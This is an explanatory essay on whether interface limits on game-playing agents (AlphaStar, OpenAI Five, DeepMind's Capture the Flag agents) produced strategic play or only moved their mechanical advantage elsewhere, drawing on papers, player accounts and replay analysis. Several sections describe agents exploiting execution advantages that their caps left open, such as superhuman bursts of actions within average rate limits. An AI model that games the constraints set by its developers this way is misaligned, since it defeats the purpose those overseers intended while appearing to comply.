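# Do interface limits make game-playing agents learn strategy, or only shift their mechanical advantage?

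## The agents, their interface limits and the question

Between 2017 and 2019, two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, trained computer programs to play commercial video games against people, some of them world champions. The programs, usually called agents, learned by reinforcement learning. An agent plays an enormous number of games, receives a numerical reward for what happens in them, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more reward.

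Unlike chess, these games run in real time, so a player with quick, accurate hands can beat one with better strategy. A computer can issue commands faster and more accurately than any human. The developers knew this and had their agents play under interface limits, which are rules on what an agent may see, or on how fast and how often it may act, that bring it closer to human conditions.

The limits held the agents to something like human speed. Observers still disagree about whether the agents then had to beat their opponents through strategy or found another mechanical advantage that nobody had thought to limit.

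### Three kinds of game

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment, normally for two players. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) and starts with a small base and a few workers. They then gather resources, construct buildings, train an army and send out scouts, because they can see only the parts of the map near their own units. A player who loses every building loses the game.

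In Dota 2, a game from Valve, two teams of five players each try to destroy the ancient, a structure in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities and earns gold to buy items. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Because players don't command an army, they give fewer orders than in StarCraft and depend more on reacting in time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats reaction time as the key measure of human dexterity in Dota and the rate of actions as the key measure in StarCraft.

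Quake III Arena is a first-person shooter, in which the player sees the world through the character's eyes. In its Capture the Flag mode, a player scores by touching the flag in the enemy base and carrying it home while the team's own flag is safe there. Tagging an opponent with the disc gadget sends them back to base, and they drop the flag if they are carrying it. Games in DeepMind's version last five minutes and take place on randomly generated maps.

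### Strategy and execution in one StarCraft fight

Strategy means choosing what to aim for and adapting that choice, which includes deciding what to build, when to fight and how to answer the opponent's plan. Execution means carrying out those decisions, which takes speed, accuracy, timing and the ability to do several things at once.

Suppose a Protoss player has a dozen Stalkers, walking machines that can shoot both ground and air units, and a scout spots the opponent making Immortals. Immortals are heavy walkers that destroy Stalkers easily but cannot hit anything that flies. The player now has a strategic decision to make. They could build Void Rays, which fly, or attack at once, before the opponent has many Immortals.

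Whatever the player decides, they have to keep producing workers, spend money as fast as it comes in, and have the building that makes Void Rays ready on time. Players call this running of the economy and production macro. Micro is the control of individual units in combat, such as pulling each damaged Stalker out of range just before it would die, so that it can shoot again.

Now suppose the player makes no decision about the Immortals but rescues every wounded Stalker at exactly the right moment, on three sides of the battle at once. The Stalkers may well win, even though the opponent built the right units to beat them. This is a mechanical edge, an advantage in execution that a human opponent cannot match by deciding better.

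Macro and micro can each involve both strategy and execution. Ordering workers on time is macro but takes no strategic thought, and deciding in the middle of a fight to abandon it is a strategic choice made during micro.

The usual measure of speed, actions per minute (APM), is a poor one because it counts redundant commands. A player who clicks ten times on the same spot has made ten actions but given one order, and professionals do this constantly. Effective actions per minute (EPM) leaves out the redundant commands. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's post announcing its first StarCraft matches, has a chart with average APM of 277 for the agent, 390 for the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and 678 for his team-mate Dario "TLO" Wünsch. The agent's average is the lowest, but DeepMind explained in a clarification five days later that TLO's figure owed much to rapid-fire hotkeys, and conceded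 that the agent's EPM in bursts was sometimes higher than either player's.

### Why a reward for winning does not favour strategy

The simplest reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. An agent π that trains on this alone maximises

J(π) = P(win) − P(loss).

J does not measure how an agent wins. An agent that wins 90% of its games and loses the rest scores 0.8, whether it out-plans its opponents or builds the same army every time and out-clicks them.

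J is the same for a clever win and a fast one, so any bias towards speed has to come from the learning process. Better micro helps within seconds, against almost any opponent, and it improves in small steps that each win a few more games. A new plan tends to make results worse before it improves them. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues imagine an agent that has learned to build ground units and handle them well. If it tries aircraft, it will handle them badly and lose more often, so trial and error steers it back to ground units. To find a working air strategy, it would have to stumble on a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. DeepMind's accompanying post, *AlphaStar* (October 2019), makes the more general point that some strategies are easier to improve than others, and that naive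 reinforcement learning narrows onto those.

A bare reward for winning is also very hard to learn from, and every one of these teams added something to it. The Capture the Flag agents learned nothing from match results alone. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own reward weights on 13 game events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). They trained 30 agents side by side. From time to time, an agent that was losing to another copied the better agent's reward weights with small random changes, so the weights evolved towards ones that helped agents win.

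OpenAI set its reward weights by hand. An enemy barracks was worth 6 points to every hero on the team, a win 5, a hero's own death −1 and a unit of gold 0.006, and everything except the win shrank in value as the game went on. Berner and colleagues also tried a small training run that rewarded only wins and losses. Somewhat to their surprise it worked, though much more slowly. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On that scale, OpenAI's hand-coded script rates about 100, the version that beat the world champions rates 254, and a lead of 8.3 points means roughly an 80% chance of winning. The agent played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game.

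Such additions mostly do not favour strategy. An agent earns the same points for gold and kills whether it gets them by planning or by aiming. OpenAI even favoured mechanics at the start. Each hero received (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average, where τ was called team spirit. OpenAI kept τ low early in training so that heroes got a clear signal about their individual fighting before they had to share rewards. The StarCraft agent in the Nature paper is the exception. Its reward for the match was the plain +1, 0 or −1, but in part of its training DeepMind also rewarded strategy directly, by giving the agent extra reward for following build orders sampled from human games.

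The reward would not stop an agent from winning on speed, so the interface was the obvious place to set limits. Earlier StarCraft programs had issued tens of thousands of actions per minute or watched the whole map at once, which made them hard to compare with humans and made some strategies useless against them. Blizzard designed StarCraft for players with human reflexes, and Vinyals and colleagues argue that it becomes a different game without those constraints.

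### The agents, in order

OpenAI's first Dota agent played a restricted one-on-one version of the game, and visitors to The International, Dota's annual championship, could play against it in 2017. Berner and colleagues mention it only briefly and give no figures for its view or speed, so it is not in the table below.

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents followed in 2018, with a journal version of the paper in Science in 2019. Their inputs are the closest to a human player's, since they receive only the screen image and the game points. The image is coarse, at 84 by 84 pixels, and so are the controls. An agent can turn by one of two fixed amounts and tilt its view by one, which together with moving, strafing, jumping and tagging makes 540 possible combinations. Humans in the same matches had a sharper picture and finer control. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute these differences to engineering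 limitations, and the low resolution follows earlier research in the same environment. Few of these limits seem to have been chosen to force clever play. Even with them, the agents responded to a new opponent at short range in less than half the time humans took.

OpenAI Five, which trained from June 2018 to April 2019, was a team of five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. It learned almost entirely by self-play, against its current version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. The game runs at 30 frames per second, and the agent observes frames in groups of four, so an event can fall anywhere in a group. The network then computes its response while the game runs for four more frames. The earliest possible response therefore comes five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, after the event. Berner and colleagues say they skipped frames to run the game faster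 and to bring reactions closer to human scale. They accepted the further delay during computation in order to use their hardware efficiently.

"Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning" cites a human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds in the laboratory for comparison, and suggests that people are probably slower in an actual game of Dota. OpenAI Five's delay did not depend on the state of the game, so it did not increase when the screen was crowded.

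At every step, OpenAI gave the network about 16,000 numbers covering everything the agent's team was allowed to know. A human has to click around the map and through menus to collect the same information. OpenAI loosened this limit partly to reduce computing costs and partly because it wanted to study planning and high-level decisions rather than image processing. Berner and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy but doubt that it does much to bias the comparison with human players.

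DeepMind's StarCraft agent, AlphaStar, beat TLO and MaNa in December 2018, and the company announced the result in January 2019. This first version received the attributes of every visible unit on the map without having to move a camera. A human player sees only one screenful at a time and has to give some attention to choosing where to look. The agent played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. After those matches, DeepMind trained a prototype with a camera for seven days, and MaNa beat it in an exhibition game.

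Of these agents, the version of AlphaStar in the October 2019 Nature paper is the one most clearly limited by design. Its camera interface gives full information only on the part of the map the agent is looking at. For enemy units that its army can see but that are off its screen, it receives the owner, the position and a display type, which marks, for instance, a building that it remembers but no longer sees. It does not receive the kind of unit. A monitoring layer between the network and the game allows at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. Camera moves count towards the 22, so looking around leaves fewer actions for giving orders. However, one agent action combines a selection, an ability and a target, which the game's own counter may register as three actions, so 22 agent actions can show up as 66.

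The agent's responses are delayed in two ways. In matches against humans, but not in training, it acts about 110 milliseconds after the frame it is responding to. It also decides in advance when it will next look at the game, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds later, and it cannot respond to anything that happens in between until it looks again. If every gap were exactly 370 milliseconds, the agent would respond to an unexpected event between 110 and 480 milliseconds after it happened.

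DeepMind worked out these conditions with Blizzard and professional players, and TLO approved them as fair. He also co-authored the paper, so his approval is not independent. Vinyals and colleagues say there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for real-time matches between humans and computers.

| Agent | What it could see | How often it could act | Reaction delay | Scripted or left out |
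|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag agents (2018 version) | Its own first-person screen, 84 × 84 pixels, 15 times a second | 15 actions a second | No set delay reported; on average 258 ms from a new opponent's appearance to an attempted tag (humans: 559 ms) | Nothing scripted; turning and tilting only in fixed steps |
| OpenAI Five (2018–2019) | Everything its team could know, all at once | One action per hero every fourth frame, 7.5 a second | 167–267 ms, average 217 ms | Scripted: ability upgrades, item purchases, item swaps, the courier. Left out: 100 of 117 heroes, and items that give control of several units |
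| AlphaStar (December 2018) | All visible units on the whole map, no camera | About 280 APM on average, with higher bursts; a looser limit than in 2019 | 350 ms on average | Two of the three races; all maps but one |
| AlphaStar (Nature, October 2019) | Full information on screen only, plus an overview of the map | At most 22 non-duplicate actions per 5 seconds, camera moves included | About 110 ms of latency, and on average 370 ms between chosen observations | No simplification of the game; all three races, four maps |

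The figures in the delay column cannot be used to rank the agents because they describe different things. OpenAI Five's figure follows from the system's design, while the Capture the Flag figure was measured from behaviour and includes the time an agent needs to turn and aim.

### What each answer predicts

An agent's chance of winning is a function W(s, e₁, …, eₙ), where s is the quality of its strategy and each e is one aspect of execution, such as actions per second, reaction delay, accuracy or the number of places it can attend to at once. An interface limit caps one or two of the e's. Training continues to raise W, and the dispute is over whether it does so by improving s or the e's that remain uncapped.

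If the limits push learning towards strategy, an agent trained under tight limits from the start should develop more varied plans than one trained under loose limits. It should scout, and change its army when the opponent changes theirs. It should still win most of its games if an experimenter reduces its remaining execution to human level, for example by spoiling some of its shots. It may lose occasional games to unfamiliar play, meaning a strategy or tactic that it met rarely or never in training, but opponents should not be able to beat it reliably that way.

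Interface limits may instead teach agents to exploit whatever mechanical advantage remains. A cap on the number of actions doesn't limit how precisely the agent places each one. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that a computer can precisely execute different actions from one step to the next, which makes its actions hard to compare with a person's. If so, an agent under a tighter cap should waste no actions, save them for the decisive fight, and favour the units that gain most from precise control. Its win rate should fall steeply if its precision is limited too. A human with ordinary mechanical skill should also be able to beat it repeatedly with the same unusual plan.

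Under either view, a limited agent should be weaker than an unlimited one, so a lower rating under tighter limits does not show which view is right. Answering that requires examining how the agent plays.

Training, rather than interface limits, may determine whether an agent learns strategy. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games and kept a human prior, meaning the tendencies it learned from that imitation. It then went through league training, in which it played against a varied pool of past and specialised agents. If its strategy came from these stages, changing the limits should make the agent stronger or weaker but leave its plans much the same. Removing the human games or the varied opponents should narrow its plans, however fast it can act.

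## The view that the limits made agents play strategically

An agent that can act only so often has to choose which actions to take, and on this view, learning to choose well amounts to learning strategy. DeepMind's researchers argued this for AlphaStar, as did TLO, a professional player who advised them. OpenAI did not make this argument for its Dota agent, though reporters who watched the agent's best-known win described much of it as strategic choices.

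### How a shortage of actions could reward strategy

Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar's cap on actions "introduces an action economy that requires prioritising actions". They say the camera imposes an "economy of attention", because the agent has to choose which area it sees fully. They don't explain how either would lead to better strategy, but the reasoning is easy to infer.

When the dozen Stalkers from the earlier example fight on three sides at once, an agent with no cap can pull back every wounded one at the right moment and still run its base perfectly. Under a cap of 22 actions in five seconds, twelve separate retreats and three camera moves use up 15. The remaining seven have to cover sending the Stalkers back in, picking targets and everything the base needs. To rescue a Stalker, the agent now has to give up the best other use of that action.

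Suppose the agent has b actions and spends k of them on the fight. These add F(k) to its chance of winning, and the other b − k actions add G(b − k). Returns diminish in both places, because a sensible agent rescues its most valuable unit first and places its most urgent order first. The best split is then the one where

F′(k) = G′(b − k),

so that one more action would help equally in either place. An agent without a cap can keep going until extra actions are useless everywhere. A capped agent has to stop controlling individual units while doing more of it would still help.

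Strategic decisions, on the other hand, take very few actions. Ordering a Void Ray takes about as many commands as ordering a Stalker, and retreating from a bad fight takes fewer than winning it. So the cap restricts micro but barely affects most strategic decisions. Scouting is an exception, since it uses both actions and camera time. Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar project, pointed out in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Oriol Vinyals* that scouting can also reveal a player's plans to the enemy.

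The cap also limits the agent's training opponents. If perfectly controlled Stalkers beat Immortals, an agent has little reason to scout for Immortals or learn to counter them. Once no player can control Stalkers perfectly, Immortals start winning again and spotting them early becomes useful. What each side built and when it chose to fight then decide more games. Because the agent is rewarded for winning, training strengthens the choices that win those games.

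The camera should work in a similar way. In an interview for Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI*, Vinyals said he wanted to see an agent recognise that it couldn't control a group of units perfectly, and decide to move them out of danger and come back to them later. An agent that sees everything and can act everywhere never needs to make that decision.

This is a good argument, but it depends on how often the cap forces the agent to choose between actions. An agent cannot save unused actions from a quiet five seconds for the next fight, so the short window mostly creates trade-offs during fights. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that DeepMind also applied longer windows to keep the average rate reasonable. These longer windows would extend the trade-offs to the rest of the game if they were tight enough to force choices there.

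A larger gap in this view is that making micro less valuable does not help an agent discover a plan. An agent that has mastered ground units still loses more games when it first tries aircraft, and a cap on actions does not make a working air strategy easier to find by chance. DeepMind's David Choi, who worked on AlphaStar's interface and wrote his 2020 master's thesis about it, makes the same point about Banshees. These Terran aircraft are worth building only if the player gets every step right. The plans have to come from another source, and AlphaStar had human games to imitate.

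### What DeepMind and its advisers claimed

In January 2019, before it introduced the tighter limits, DeepMind was already attributing AlphaStar's victories over TLO and MaNa to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making, rather than superior click-rate", faster reactions or the view of the whole map. It cited the agent's lower average APM and its reaction delay.

After the matches, DeepMind trained two new agents against the same league, one with a view of the whole map and one with a camera. The camera agent was almost as strong as the whole-map agent on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, at more than 7,000 MMR. DeepMind added that the agents that beat TLO and MaNa had behaved as if they had a camera, switching their attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much as the two professionals did.

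The comparison is decent evidence that the whole-map view wasn't decisive, at least in games between agents. It provides no evidence about click rate, and an average APM can hide very fast bursts. The claim is also worded so broadly that a battle won by superb unit control could count in its favour, because "micro-strategic" decision-making includes some unit control as strategy. Shamus (2019), in *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, called the agent groundbreaking but complained that DeepMind had made it sound as though the agent played under human-like restrictions.

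Vinyals stated the view most directly when the Nature paper came out in October, telling Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar's skills "were made possible because of the limitations we imposed". TLO agreed, saying that before the limits the play had been "a little bit degenerate", with the agent often favouring a single unit and ending the game with one perfectly executed attack. He saw more diverse strategies very soon after the APM restrictions came in, and concluded that when something is less capable mechanically, "more intelligence might emerge". Vinyals and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for an experiment in which an agent with a looser cap was weaker.

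TLO's account is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's claims in January. He didn't say exactly which versions he meant, but the well-known agents, which had beaten him and MaNa, had looser limits. If those agents relied on one unit and one perfect attack, better decisions probably don't explain their ten wins. If they were already excellent strategists, they had less strategy left to learn under the tighter limits. DeepMind could reply that the January agents had limits too and that tighter ones strengthened the same effect, but that claim is weaker than either of the original two.

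TLO was one of very few people who watched the agents change, and he says they changed soon after DeepMind introduced the restrictions. That timing matters because DeepMind also changed a great deal else between January and October. It rebuilt the league, restarted training from agents that had only imitated humans, added two races and trained for 44 days instead of 14. Any of these could have broadened the agent's play. But the evidence for the timing is one person's recollection, given to a reporter, and TLO belonged to the team whose work he was describing.

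TLO's formal statement in the Nature paper is more modest. He calls the agent's control excellent and precise but says a human could reach that level in theory, and he finds the agent better than people at some things and worse at others. He also reports that when he attacks in several places at once, the agent doesn't always catch everything. An economy of attention would have this effect. His account shows that the camera made the agent weaker at multitasking, but not that the agent planned better as a result.

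Of the three professionals whom DeepMind quoted in October, only TLO said that the limits had changed the agent's strategy. The other two, who had also advised the team, praised the agent but gave the view less support. MaNa found it exciting that the agent had developed strategies unlike those of human players, and said that the caps and the camera made for compelling games, though he could still spot weaknesses. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said that the agent had the speed of the best professionals and a style entirely its own, but he attributed that style to league training and did not mention the limits.

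MaNa had already praised the agent in January, when the limits were looser, for using different strategies in almost every game. But DeepMind had him play a different agent from its league each time, so the variety across five games doesn't show that any single agent could change its plan.

Choi defends human-like limits on other grounds, by comparing StarCraft with chess. With no time limit, chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, and with a limit of one microsecond per move, it becomes a contest in writing fast code with almost no room for planning. Either change removes the interesting problem, even though the rules are still those of chess. Choi therefore treats fairness as a proxy for working on the right problem. This is a convincing reason to impose limits, but it concerns the choice of problem, and an agent may still find an unintended solution to a well-chosen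 one.

### OpenAI Five against the world champions

The action-economy argument mostly doesn't apply to Dota. OpenAI Five could give each hero an order every fourth frame, so acting now never reduced the number of actions it could take later, and it had no camera to move. Its reaction delay limited what it could gain from reflexes, and each hero is a single unit, which leaves less to micromanage than an army does. If limits encouraged strategy in Dota, they did so by making reflexes less valuable.

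OpenAI Five beat OG, the team that had won The International the year before, 2–0 in a best-of-three match in San Francisco on 13 April 2019. According to Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch*, the rules barred several items and the ability to scan the map, in addition to the usual restrictions on heroes and extra units.

Win.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG opened with an unorthodox line-up meant to exploit two suspected weaknesses, early ambushes and anything random. This seemed to work at first. According to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019), the agent got the first kill within ten seconds, but OG led by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes. The agent then broke through to the towers guarding OG's base, and OG never recovered. "I thought we had game one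 for sure," said OG's Johan "N0tail" Sundstein. The second game was more one-sided, as the agent killed heroes early and steadily widened its lead.

Of OpenAI Five's choices, its early buybacks drew the most comment. A player whose hero has died can wait for it to return or pay gold to bring it back at once. Humans usually save that gold for late in the game, when the wait is long and a missing hero can lose them the match. OpenAI Five bought its heroes back early and sent them straight into fights. Player.One called these buybacks the turning point of the first game, and Upcomer reported that they surprised OG and kept up the pressure. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chairman, said that humans in test games had laughed at the bots' buybacks and then lost.

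Berner and colleagues describe other habits that look strategic. Human teams tend to assign each hero to one part of the map and move it only occasionally, while OpenAI Five moved heroes back and forth much more often. It also used items and slow-recharging abilities that humans would have saved for a better moment. Early in training, it forced large group fights and could not recover if they went badly. Later, it attacked aggressively when it was well ahead and avoided fights to collect gold when it was behind.

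That last change is the best sign of strategy in the Dota evidence, because the agent was adjusting its aims to the state of the game. But Berner and colleagues present it as a result of further training and don't connect it with the reaction delay. They also think their hand-set rewards probably influenced the agent's style. When OpenAI (2019) explained why the agent had beaten OG after losing at The International in 2018, it credited eight times as much training compute. None of this is evidence against the agent having learned strategy, but it gives little reason to attribute that learning to the limits.

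### When a winning choice depends on execution

An unusual choice that wins may simply be a good one. It may also be good only for a player with that agent's execution. In the notation used earlier, where s is strategy and e is execution, an agent can be right to prefer a new plan s′ to the usual plan s because

W(s′, e_agent) > W(s, e_agent),

while a human who copies it loses more often:

W(s′, e_human) < W(s, e_human).

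Both inequalities can hold at once. Watching the agent win tests only the first, and a human player has to try the plan to test the second.

StarCraft players normally stop adding workers to a base once there are enough to mine it efficiently, since each further worker brings in less. DeepMind reported that agents in AlphaStar's league went past this point to strengthen their economy. Any player could benefit from doing so, because the spare workers replace any that the enemy kills and can start mining at a new base as soon as it opens. But the resources spent on workers don't go into the army, so for a few minutes the player must hold off attacks with fewer units. An agent with very precise control might survive those minutes when a human would not.

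The same league learned to sacrifice two Oracles, fast aircraft that are good at killing workers, to disrupt the opponent's economy. Execution matters more obviously here, because the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the Oracles do enough damage before they die.

If professionals also built extra workers and did better, that would be strong evidence that the idea works without the agent's mechanical advantage, but there is little evidence that they did. TLO said in January 2019 that the agent had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of, and Kelazhur said it made him question how much of the game professionals had explored. Neither said that he or anyone else had adopted a new strategy, and DeepMind's announcements don't mention any professional who had. Replays record how many workers each player built, so a researcher could settle the matter by comparing professional Protoss games from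 before and after January 2019, allowing for changes Blizzard made to the game in the meantime. Until somebody does, it is plausible but undocumented that humans learned from an agent to overproduce workers.

Early buybacks in Dota raise the same difficulty. They can make strategic sense because a hero who returns at once may find the enemy wounded and out of abilities, and winning the fight can earn back the gold. How often that happens depends on what the hero can do in the next half-minute. OpenAI Five's heroes were controlled by copies of one network, saw the same information and never needed to discuss whether to regroup. A human team that bought back at the same moment might arrive one at a time and lose both the fight and the gold.

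The agent's willingness to attack with badly wounded heroes depends even more on its particular abilities. Berner and colleagues credit it with a finely tuned sense of when the risk was worth taking. The network received each hero's health as an exact number at every step, whereas a human has to judge it at a glance during a fight, so a person could understand the agent's decision completely and still be wrong to copy it. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its paper identifies a professional team that adopted buybacks from the agent. OG's defeat shows that buybacks worked for OpenAI Five, but not whether they would work for OG.

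## The view that the limits moved the advantage to other kinds of execution

Critics of these projects expected agents to learn plans that work only for a player with the agent's own mechanical skill. They argue that an interface limit restricts only one of the many aspects of execution that help an agent win. Training then improves the others, and the agent gains a different mechanical advantage instead of a better strategy. Players and bloggers made this argument mostly about AlphaStar, based at first on the January 2019 broadcast and later on replay files.

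### What one cap leaves free

A cap on the average rate of actions still allows bursts. If an agent may take N actions in T seconds, it can take all of them in a shorter period of τ seconds, at a rate of N/τ, and then wait. Human players can't save actions for a burst like this, because their hands can't move any faster at decisive moments than at other times.

A tighter cap over a shorter window removes most of the bursts, but some actions can still achieve more than others. As an invented example, suppose a professional makes 25 actions in five seconds of fighting, and ten of them repeat an earlier command or land slightly off target. An agent under AlphaStar's later cap makes 22, all as intended. The agent makes fewer actions in total but more useful ones, 22 to the professional's 15. Professionals do repeat commands all the time, and AlphaStar couldn't make mouse errors because DeepMind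 connected it directly to the game's raw interface.

A reaction delay leaves a similar gap. It limits how soon an agent can respond, but people are often slower than their reflexes allow because, for example, they are looking at another part of the map. An agent that always responds in a quarter of a second therefore has an advantage over a human whose best time is a quarter of a second.

A cap on actions may even make the remaining kinds of execution more valuable. When actions are scarce, each misplaced one does more harm, so training rewards precision more strongly. Supporters of the limits argue that the same scarcity forces an agent to set priorities. Both effects can occur at once, and it is unclear from the argument alone which is larger.

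### The dispute of January 2019

When DeepMind announced AlphaStar's ten wins, it pointed out that the agent had acted more slowly on average than either professional. Vinyals gave the exact caps on its actions per minute (APM) in answers to viewers' questions. Alex Irpan, who works in machine learning and used to follow professional StarCraft, lists three of them as 600 APM over 5 seconds, 400 over 15 and 300 over 60. A fourth cap limited the agent to 320 APM over 30 seconds.

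These caps allow 50 actions in 5 seconds, 100 in 15, 160 in 30 and 300 in 60. An agent could take all 50 actions within a single second, a rate of 3,000 APM, if it did nothing for the other four.

The game probably limited the agent to a lower peak rate. StarCraft II advances in steps of about 45 milliseconds, and the later version of AlphaStar issues at most one action per step. If the January version worked the same way, 50 actions took at least 2.25 seconds, or about 1,330 APM. The agent could then take another 50 in the next five seconds before the 15-second cap stopped it, which still allowed two very fast bursts in one fight.

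Irpan reports that viewers saw AlphaStar's APM reach 900 and sometimes 1,500 during the matches, far above anything seen from a human. The agent may still have stayed within its caps, because Blizzard's counter can count one agent action more than once.

The fourth game against MaNa was the most disputed. He had built Immortals, the standard answer to Stalkers. AlphaStar split its Stalkers into three groups that attacked his army from different sides, and used Blink, a short teleport, to move them in and out of the fight. It destroyed every Immortal and won the game. Irpan thought that the agent sometimes built Stalkers "in pure defiance of common sense", and that investing so heavily in them might work only with superhuman micro.

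The view of the whole map gave the agent another advantage, which a cap on actions could not remove. In one game, MaNa built Dark Templars, which are permanently cloaked. Irpan says that AlphaStar started building Observers, which reveal cloaked units, as soon as the Dark Templars came into range. Building Observers is the right strategic response, and a human would have chosen it too, but a human first has to notice a faint shimmer on the screen while doing several other things. The agent received the cloaked unit as an entry in a list.

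When asked after the matches whether decisions or mechanics had beaten him, MaNa said mechanics. He said that AlphaStar had won whenever the armies were similar in size and that the games had contained few crucial decisions. He also thought it had relied stubbornly on basic units. His answer contradicts DeepMind's claim that superior decisions had won the matches. A losing player may prefer to blame mechanics, but MaNa was better placed than almost anyone to judge.

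Irpan was less bothered than most. He thinks everything DeepMind said was true, and that people were angry because its talk of human-like limits had implied a fair match. He argues that nobody would have complained if AlphaStar had openly used thousands of APM throughout. He also suggested that DeepMind add a cap on actions over a window of about one second, to see whether the agent had to learn something new without its Stalker control.

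### Pietikäinen's explanation

In an essay written soon after the broadcast, Aleksi Pietikäinen tried to explain why the caps had been so loose. He argued that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, that DeepMind had failed to hold it to human limits, and that the company most likely knew this. By his figures, AlphaStar played in bursts of more than 1,000 APM for five seconds at a time and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second. The fastest humans cannot sustain more than 500 for longer than a second or two.

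The burst figures are too high. A rate of 1,000 APM for five seconds means about 83 actions, but the cap allowed only 50, so Blizzard's counter must have recorded some commands more than once.

He suggests that AlphaStar learned to spam-click, or repeat commands to no purpose, from the human games it first imitated. Under a strict cap, these wasted clicks would use up actions that the agent needed for learning to play. According to Boing Boing's summary of the essay, he conjectures that DeepMind had to loosen the caps to get past the spam, and that the agent then developed strategies that depended on superhuman bursts.

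Vinyals confirmed the first step, saying that the agents often spammed move commands and that this probably came from imitation. DeepMind has not confirmed that the spam was the reason for the loose caps.

One of two good objections from readers of the essay was that the problem looked easy to fix. DeepMind could have removed useless clicks from the recorded games, or given the agent a tiny penalty for every action. A company that wanted a strict cap would probably have tried one of these fixes before accepting a loose cap.

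The other objection was that a click cannot be both spam and a superhuman action. If most of the 1,000 APM was spam, the agent's useful speed was much lower and the matches were fairer than they looked. If most of it was useful, the agent had a large mechanical edge but had largely stopped spamming, at least in fights. Pietikäinen could answer that the agent spammed first and produced useful bursts later, once the caps were loose. That answer is consistent, but it requires the agent to have unlearned spamming, which he says it could not do.

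DeepMind's later design offers some indirect evidence. The October version also began by imitating human games, yet it reached Grandmaster level under a cap of 22 actions in five seconds, less than half the earlier limit of 50. Spam clicking therefore did not make a tight cap impossible. But the new cap counted only non-duplicate actions, so repeated clicks no longer used up the allowance. If spam had been a problem under the old rule, that would have been a good reason for the change, though Vinyals and colleagues do not give it as theirs.

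Pietikäinen's accusation that DeepMind knew is the weakest part of his case. The company had asked TLO and Blizzard about the caps, and it was open about the single map, the single race and the missing camera. Boing Boing thought it more likely that the agent's low average speed had misled DeepMind. DeepMind's motives also have little bearing on how AlphaStar won, which the replays can help show.

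### Korzekwa's study of the replays

A StarCraft replay file contains every command each player gave. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, used these files to compare AlphaStar's speed in fights with that of professionals. He wrote the article for AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress.

He began by dividing the second game against MaNa into five-second stretches. These first figures support DeepMind's position, because AlphaStar had a lower APM than MaNa both on average (180 against 270) and in each player's fastest five seconds (495 against 615).

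Korzekwa then looked at what each player was doing at those moments. MaNa reached his peak early in the game, when little was happening, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without ordering either to do anything new. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game. It moved its army into MaNa's base in a tight group, concentrated fire on his most vulnerable units and lifted others off the ground so they could not fight. Then it attacked his workers. It also gave a few orders at home during the battle to keep production going.

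To find out how fast humans are in combat, he asked users of a StarCraft forum to name exceptionally fast professionals and collected 51 tournament replays. He dropped replays that would no longer open or that repeated a player, race match-up or map, and stopped once he had enough, which left 15. He recorded around ten peaks per game in these and the five MaNa games. About half were the fastest five-second stretches from any part of the game, and the rest came only from fights, which he identified by watching the replays.

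Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat, most of their peaks lay between 200 and 350, and the few much higher ones nearly always included spam clicks or production orders mixed in with the fighting. Once Korzekwa set those aside, he could not say with confidence that any human had exceeded 400 to 450.

He found 14 stretches of combat in which AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds, and six in which it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds. He saw no misplaced clicks or spam in them. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 during a fight in every game it won against MaNa. He recorded no peak above 215 for the slowest human winner in his sample, but says he may have missed a higher one in that game.

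These results explain how the agent could be superhuman while obeying its caps. A rate of 500 APM is about 42 actions in five seconds, below the permitted 50. Vinyals said that DeepMind had taken the caps from human statistics, and 600 APM over five seconds is close to the human peaks that Korzekwa measured outside combat. But humans reach those speeds by pressing the same keys repeatedly. In a ten-second burst of 600 APM by Serral, one of the best players in the world, about a third of the actions came from holding down a key to turn larvae into soldiers. AlphaStar was allowed the same number of actions and could use all of them for aimed commands in battle.

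Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, and he is comfortable saying that its advantage was large enough to affect the result substantially. But he also thinks the question is harder to settle than many critics believed. He isn't an expert player, and he judged by eye what counted as combat. His software sometimes placed events a few seconds off, a large error when each stretch lasts only five seconds. He also relied on a small group of people to name the fast players.

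I would not expect these errors to remove the whole difference.

They would have to be large and all in the same direction, since most human combat peaks were at or below 350 and AlphaStar reached nearly 500 in every win over MaNa. A bigger weakness is that the study measured how fast AlphaStar played, which doesn't show how fast it needed to play to win. A player who wins at 500 APM might also have won at 300, and replays cannot rule this out.

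### Whether speed is enough to explain the wins

Speed alone does not win StarCraft games. Irpan points out that older programs took thousands of actions per minute but played far below professional level because they lacked a good strategy. He also credits AlphaStar with good judgement in combat. Controlling units in a fight requires many small decisions about when to advance or retreat, based on which units are nearby, who has the better position and where the rest of the enemy army might be.

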